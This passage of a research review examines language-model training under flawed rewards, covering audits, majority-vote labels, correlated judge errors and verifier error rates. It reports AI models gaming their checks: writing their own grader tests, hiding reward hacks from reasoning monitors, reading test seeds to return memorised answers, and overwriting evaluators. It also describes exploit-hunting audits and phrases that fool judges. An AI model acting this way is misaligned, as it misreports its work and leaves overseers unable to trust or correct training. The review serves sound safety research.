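The task is highly artificial. There are only 16 possible rules and 64 inputs, and the prompt supplies the shortcut, a hint that the model can copy. The demonstrations had already taught the model both to copy the hint and to solve the problem, so reinforcement learning only had to make one more likely than the other. The audits took no effort and were always right. The results show that a few audits can reverse the direction of training. They do not show that this works when errors are varied or honest solutions are hard to find.

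### Choosing which responses to audit

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They trained a Qwen3-4B model on LeetCode programming problems in an environment where the model could define the test function that the grader ran. Training began from a checkpoint that already cheated this way in about a quarter of its responses. The audit ran the full test suite on up to a third of the accepted responses.

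The effect of audits depended on the reward given to a caught error. Suppose a group of eight contains two accepted errors and six rejected responses. Each error has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected response −0.58. If audits lower the errors' reward from 1 to 0, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If audits lower it to −1, every advantage changes sign, and training discourages the errors as strongly as it would have reinforced them.

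With random audits of a third of accepted responses, even this penalty is too small. An accepted error still earns an average of ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 = ⅓, more than the 0 for an honest failure. Li and colleagues instead audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted responses. In a group of eight, an accepted error has an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only accepted response but only +0.38 if it is one of seven, so an audit in the first case corrects a much larger advantage.

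| Method on LeetCode, penalty for caught errors | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| No audits | 53% |
| Random responses | 46–56% |
| Random groups | 36–52% |
| Groups with fewest accepted responses first | At most 0.2% |

The ranges cover three runs. The targeted method also used about half as many audits as the random methods, because its budget shrank as cheating disappeared. It failed when the budget covered only a tenth of accepted responses.

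Li and colleagues adapted the projected correction to suit their optimiser because the original form had made the policy collapse within a single step. They tried the adapted version in another coding task, where about a quarter of responses cheated at the start. In one run of each version, cheating rose to 64.8% with the projection and was 15.2% without it. The method still rewards accepted errors and relies on a separate correction to outweigh that reward.

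In the same task, random audits suppressed cheating when each caught error carried a larger penalty to compensate for the errors they missed. But accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with targeted audits. Auditing every accepted response came within about two points of targeted audits, so the loss probably came from the noise that large, rare penalties add.

### Buying correct answers for some problems

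Trusted labels can also take the form of answer keys. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the verifier that needs no answer key is a majority vote, which counts the most common answer in a group as correct. Training on these votes can reinforce the model's own mistakes until accuracy collapses. The method obtains the true answer for 20% of problems.

| Labels used to train Qwen3-8B | Average score on six mathematics benchmarks |
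|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 35.5 |
| True answers for a targeted 20%, reliable votes for some others | 43.6 |
| True answers for all problems | 44.6 |

Getting true answers for randomly chosen problems didn't help because the wrong votes on the other problems remained. The targeted method trains two small classifiers during the run. One predicts which votes are reliable, and the other predicts where a true answer would change the advantages most. The method gets true answers for the problems the second classifier picks and discards the remaining problems whose votes are predicted to be unreliable. Part of its gain therefore comes from training on fewer wrong labels.

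Other methods start with a fixed labelled set. *TraPO* (2025) uses one to decide which votes on unlabelled problems to trust. With 10% of the labels, it nearly matches fully supervised training. In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare the internal features of correct and incorrect responses to labelled problems, then use the difference to judge votes on unlabelled problems. They report that training with 10% of the labels gave better results than full supervision.

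All three methods assume that correct and wrong responses differ in similar ways on labelled and unlabelled problems. The impossibility results show that some such assumption is necessary, because without one, a label for one problem gives no information about another.

The additional check need not be very accurate if the method uses it cautiously. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier whose acceptances were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Using its verdicts to adjust each vote's weight improved on plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using them to exclude votes made results worse.

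A check has to meet a higher standard when it is the final authority. Li and colleagues treat the full test suite as reliable, but they warn that if a trusted check has blind spots, training will push the model towards them.

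## Which of the theorems' assumptions hold when language models are trained

Each guarantee so far depends on assumptions about the errors, and language-model training rarely meets all of them.

| Result | What it assumes | Does language-model training meet the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Every learner does badly in some environment | Any true reward can occur with any corruption | No, because developers know a lot about the task and the checker |
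| A majority vote over cross-checks recovers the true reward | Fewer than half of the observations of each state are wrong | Sometimes, but judges often make the same mistakes |
| Decoupled approval removes the incentive to tamper | Tampering raises every score equally | Rarely, because most errors depend on the response being scored |
| Quantilising limits the loss from corrupt states | Few corrupt states and many good ones | Not on hard prompts, where good responses are rare |
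| Surrogate rewards are right on average | Known error rates that depend only on the true reward | Rarely |
| Robust learners' losses depend on the corruption budget | A budget that is small compared with the length of training | Only if developers repair flawed tasks instead of reusing them |
| Random flips slow learning without changing where it ends | Fixed rates, independent flips, a positive J and no KL penalty | J is often positive, but rates change and errors cluster |
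| Tests before training predict which flaw a model will exploit | Someone has already thought of the flaw | Sometimes |
| Audits can reduce accepted errors and increase correct responses | A fixed verifier, no false negatives and audits that cover every accepted error | Rarely |

### Error rates that change

A judge's error rate depends partly on which model's answers it judges. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepted 95% of the correct answers from both, J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, would be 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 0.12 for Qwen3-32B's.

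Zhou and colleagues compared the models on the same problems, so differences in difficulty don't explain the drop. Weaker models more often make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tend to carry an early mistake consistently through to the end, so their wrong solutions look sound.

This experiment compares two models rather than following one through training, and it may be weak evidence about verifiers that have an answer key. Gupta and Joshi do report some evidence from training, in a run that used the model's own majority answers as the key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps, while the observed reward kept rising. In another experiment, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly credited as training went on, the share it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong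 judge showed no such trend.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A model can reduce such a penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

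If those features track the number of hacks, there were later 126 hacks for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have missed four times as many hacks as at the start, while seeing an apparent large improvement. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model's training.

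### Errors that occur together

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* uses a formula from survey sampling to convert the correlation of 0.53 between checker errors in a group of eight into a number of independent observations:

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

The correlation was near zero for answers with units or percent signs, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. These errors come from rule-based verdicts, without human labels.

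A correlation across all prompts doesn't prove that errors on the same prompt are dependent. Suppose a checker makes no mistakes on half of the prompts and decides by coin toss on the other half. The correlation over all prompts is 1/3, although the errors on any single prompt are independent. The equation from Rad and colleagues still applies to each prompt, but with J = 1 on the first half and J = 0 on the second. The overall error rates give J = 0.5, which is wrong for every prompt. Neither a correction based on that average nor longer training can help the model learn from the second half.

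Correlated errors also weaken panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the total above 1 / 0.39 ≈ 2.6 independent votes.

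The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so no way of counting their votes could have given the right answer on those. People often disagree about such labels, and judges may do better on questions with a definite answer. But Kohli found a similar lack of independence when judges chose the better of two responses.

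Running several checks in sequence has the same weakness. If three checks each independently accept 10% of wrong answers, only 0.1% of wrong answers pass all three. But if all three accept the same 10%, then 10% still pass. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore models the false positive rate as varying from one wrong answer to another. It recommends measuring the rate on the mistakes the model makes, since a verifier that catches random errors well may still miss these.

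### Too many responses to revisit

Some of the theorems assume that an agent visits every state, often many times. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, so training can sample only a tiny fraction of them.

A limit on the number of corrupt states is also hard to apply. If a verifier accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, a huge number of wrong responses pass, even if the untrained model would write such a response only once in a million attempts. Limiting the probability of these responses under the untrained model, as quantilising over a base distribution does, is more useful. But this limit protects only a policy that stays close to the untrained model.

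Repeated readings are easier to get than repeated visits, since a developer can send the same response to a judge 15 times without waiting for the model to write it again. But repeated readings can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

A neural network, such as the distributional reward critic, can learn from similar responses instead of exact repeats. This requires similar responses to have similar reward errors, an assumption that fails if adding one word changes the verdict.

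### What audits of verifiers find

Gupta and Joshi collected measured error rates for several kinds of verifier. J in the table follows from the other two columns.

| Verifier and test | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model AceMath-7B, tested on deliberately spoiled answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

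Random flips at these rates would slow learning without reversing it. But Moya and colleagues assume that a verifier never rejects a correct response, and all three verifiers reject some. This error is much more common outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, but 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions.

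A checker's settings can matter as much as its type. Xin tested four checkers on rewritten correct answers. Two of them were configurations of the same software library, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In one of these two, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the false rejections, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one.

Xin also found a checker whose false positives depend on the size of the correct answer. It allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it rejects 1,001 when the answer is 1,000 but accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. Overall, it accepted 16% of answers that were off by one, but this average hides the difference between 0% for correct answers below 10,000 and 100% for those of 10,000 or more.

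Models may seldom write the variants that Xin constructed. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* found that, on real responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, switching between rule-based checkers changed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. Constructed tests are good at finding flaws, but they don't measure the error rate during training.

For unit tests, the measured rate of flaws also depends on which model looks for them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) gave language models the tests and part of the correct fix for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests. The models tried to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem, and Rajan counted a patch only if it passed and behaved differently from the correct fix. By this measure, with the same tests, 22.4% of the tasks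 were exploitable when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches and 57.8% when the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did.

Skipping the comparison with the correct fix would have raised the first figure to 28.6%, because in three tasks every patch that passed was the correct fix itself. The tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit which found that the tests reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from the same set.

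Deliberate attacks show which errors are possible but not how often they enter training, so Rajan examined 873 accepted patches from data used to train an open coding model. The sample excluded patches identical to the correct fix. Of the 873, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case mentioned in the task description. Many of these differences were harmless, and a language model judged 6.9% of all the patches to be wrong. Other reviews put the share at 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person checked the labels. One of the wrong patches detected the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a prepared table.

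Judges can have a low error rate on ordinary answers but a high one on unusual text. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock phrases such as "Thought Process:" raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

### How flawed and sound tasks affect each other

The earlier verifier, which reverses every verdict on a quarter of the prompts, would limit accuracy to 75% if the model learned each prompt separately. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose a single parameter controls accuracy on all of them. Training on three quarters of the prompts raises accuracy, and training on the other quarter lowers it by the same amount per prompt, so accuracy rises towards 100% at half the usual speed. If the verifier reversed its verdicts on more than half of the prompts, accuracy would fall towards zero.

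Real networks lie between these two cases, and the effect of training depends largely on whether the model can distinguish the flawed tasks from the rest. Suppose a shortcut always passes on 20% of coding tasks and never on the others, while an honest attempt passes 30% of the time on any task. If the model can't tell the tasks apart, the average reward is 0.2 for the shortcut and 0.3 for honest attempts, so training discourages the shortcut. If it can, the shortcut's reward on the flawed tasks is 1, so training encourages the shortcut on those tasks only.

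If honest attempts succeed only 10% of the time, the shortcut earns more even for a model that can't tell the tasks apart. This fits a finding Gupta and Joshi describe, that models able to overwrite their evaluator learned to do so most readily when honest rewards were scarce. Adding sound tasks should therefore help most when the model can solve some of them and can't easily tell them from flawed ones.

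Damage can also spread beyond the kind of task used in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, training on uncorrected noisy rewards lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a test of science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9. They also describe six models first trained on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other four cheated little or not at all.

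Learning to exploit rewards may also change a model's behavior more broadly. Rajan cites research in which reward hacking learned in production coding environments led to broader misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment scores rose when models began to exploit their rewards, but not in runs where models never learned to do so. When prompts during training described exploiting the reward as acceptable, misalignment stayed close to the level of models that had never learned to do it. Training on synthetic documents with the same message changed the beliefs the model stated, but did not prevent reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment.

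### Whether the theorems are too pessimistic or too optimistic

The impossibility theorem may seem too pessimistic for language models. Their pretraining data includes text about kitchens, showers and arithmetic, so they may recognise some of the mirrored environments as absurd.

Such knowledge can make a poor source of rewards useful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that rewarded a model for matching its own majority answers. Only 37% of those answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong responses didn't match the wrong majority answer and so correctly earned no reward. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.9 to 40.2, although the model may have seen some of the problems before.

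A model's knowledge doesn't automatically correct its rewards, because a false reward reinforces a wrong answer even if the model could have recognised the mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that in larger training runs, every reward that came only from the model eventually led to collapse, usually by about 1,000 steps. Pretraining also gives a model knowledge that helps it exploit a verifier, such as how to write a convincing wrong proof or code that recognises a test.

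The theorems about random flips may instead be too optimistic, because capable models can find errors that seem too rare to matter. Suppose one response in a million exploits a flaw in the reward. A run of 1,000 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 responses to each, samples about 8 million responses, so the model would exploit the flaw about eight times. If the other 15 responses to the same prompt fail, the one that exploits the flaw gets an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.87. Each such update makes the model more likely to exploit the flaw again, though eight may not be enough for the behaviour to spread.

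Rajan's comparison of the two Claude models supports this concern, since the newer model found exploits in more than twice as many tasks. However, both models had instructions to look for exploits, and a more capable model can also solve more tasks honestly, which reduces the advantage of using an exploit. Some checkers withstand strong attackers. In Rajan's tests, an AI agent tried to cheat on 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science and failed on all of them.

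Both criticisms can be right because they concern different theorems. Developers usually know enough to rule out the worst environments in the impossibility proof. But they can rarely justify treating a verifier's errors as random flips, unless the errors come from chance, such as a judge's random sampling. The risk is greatest on hard tasks with few tests, where rewards for correct solutions are rare and a capable model can gain the most reward by exploiting a flaw.
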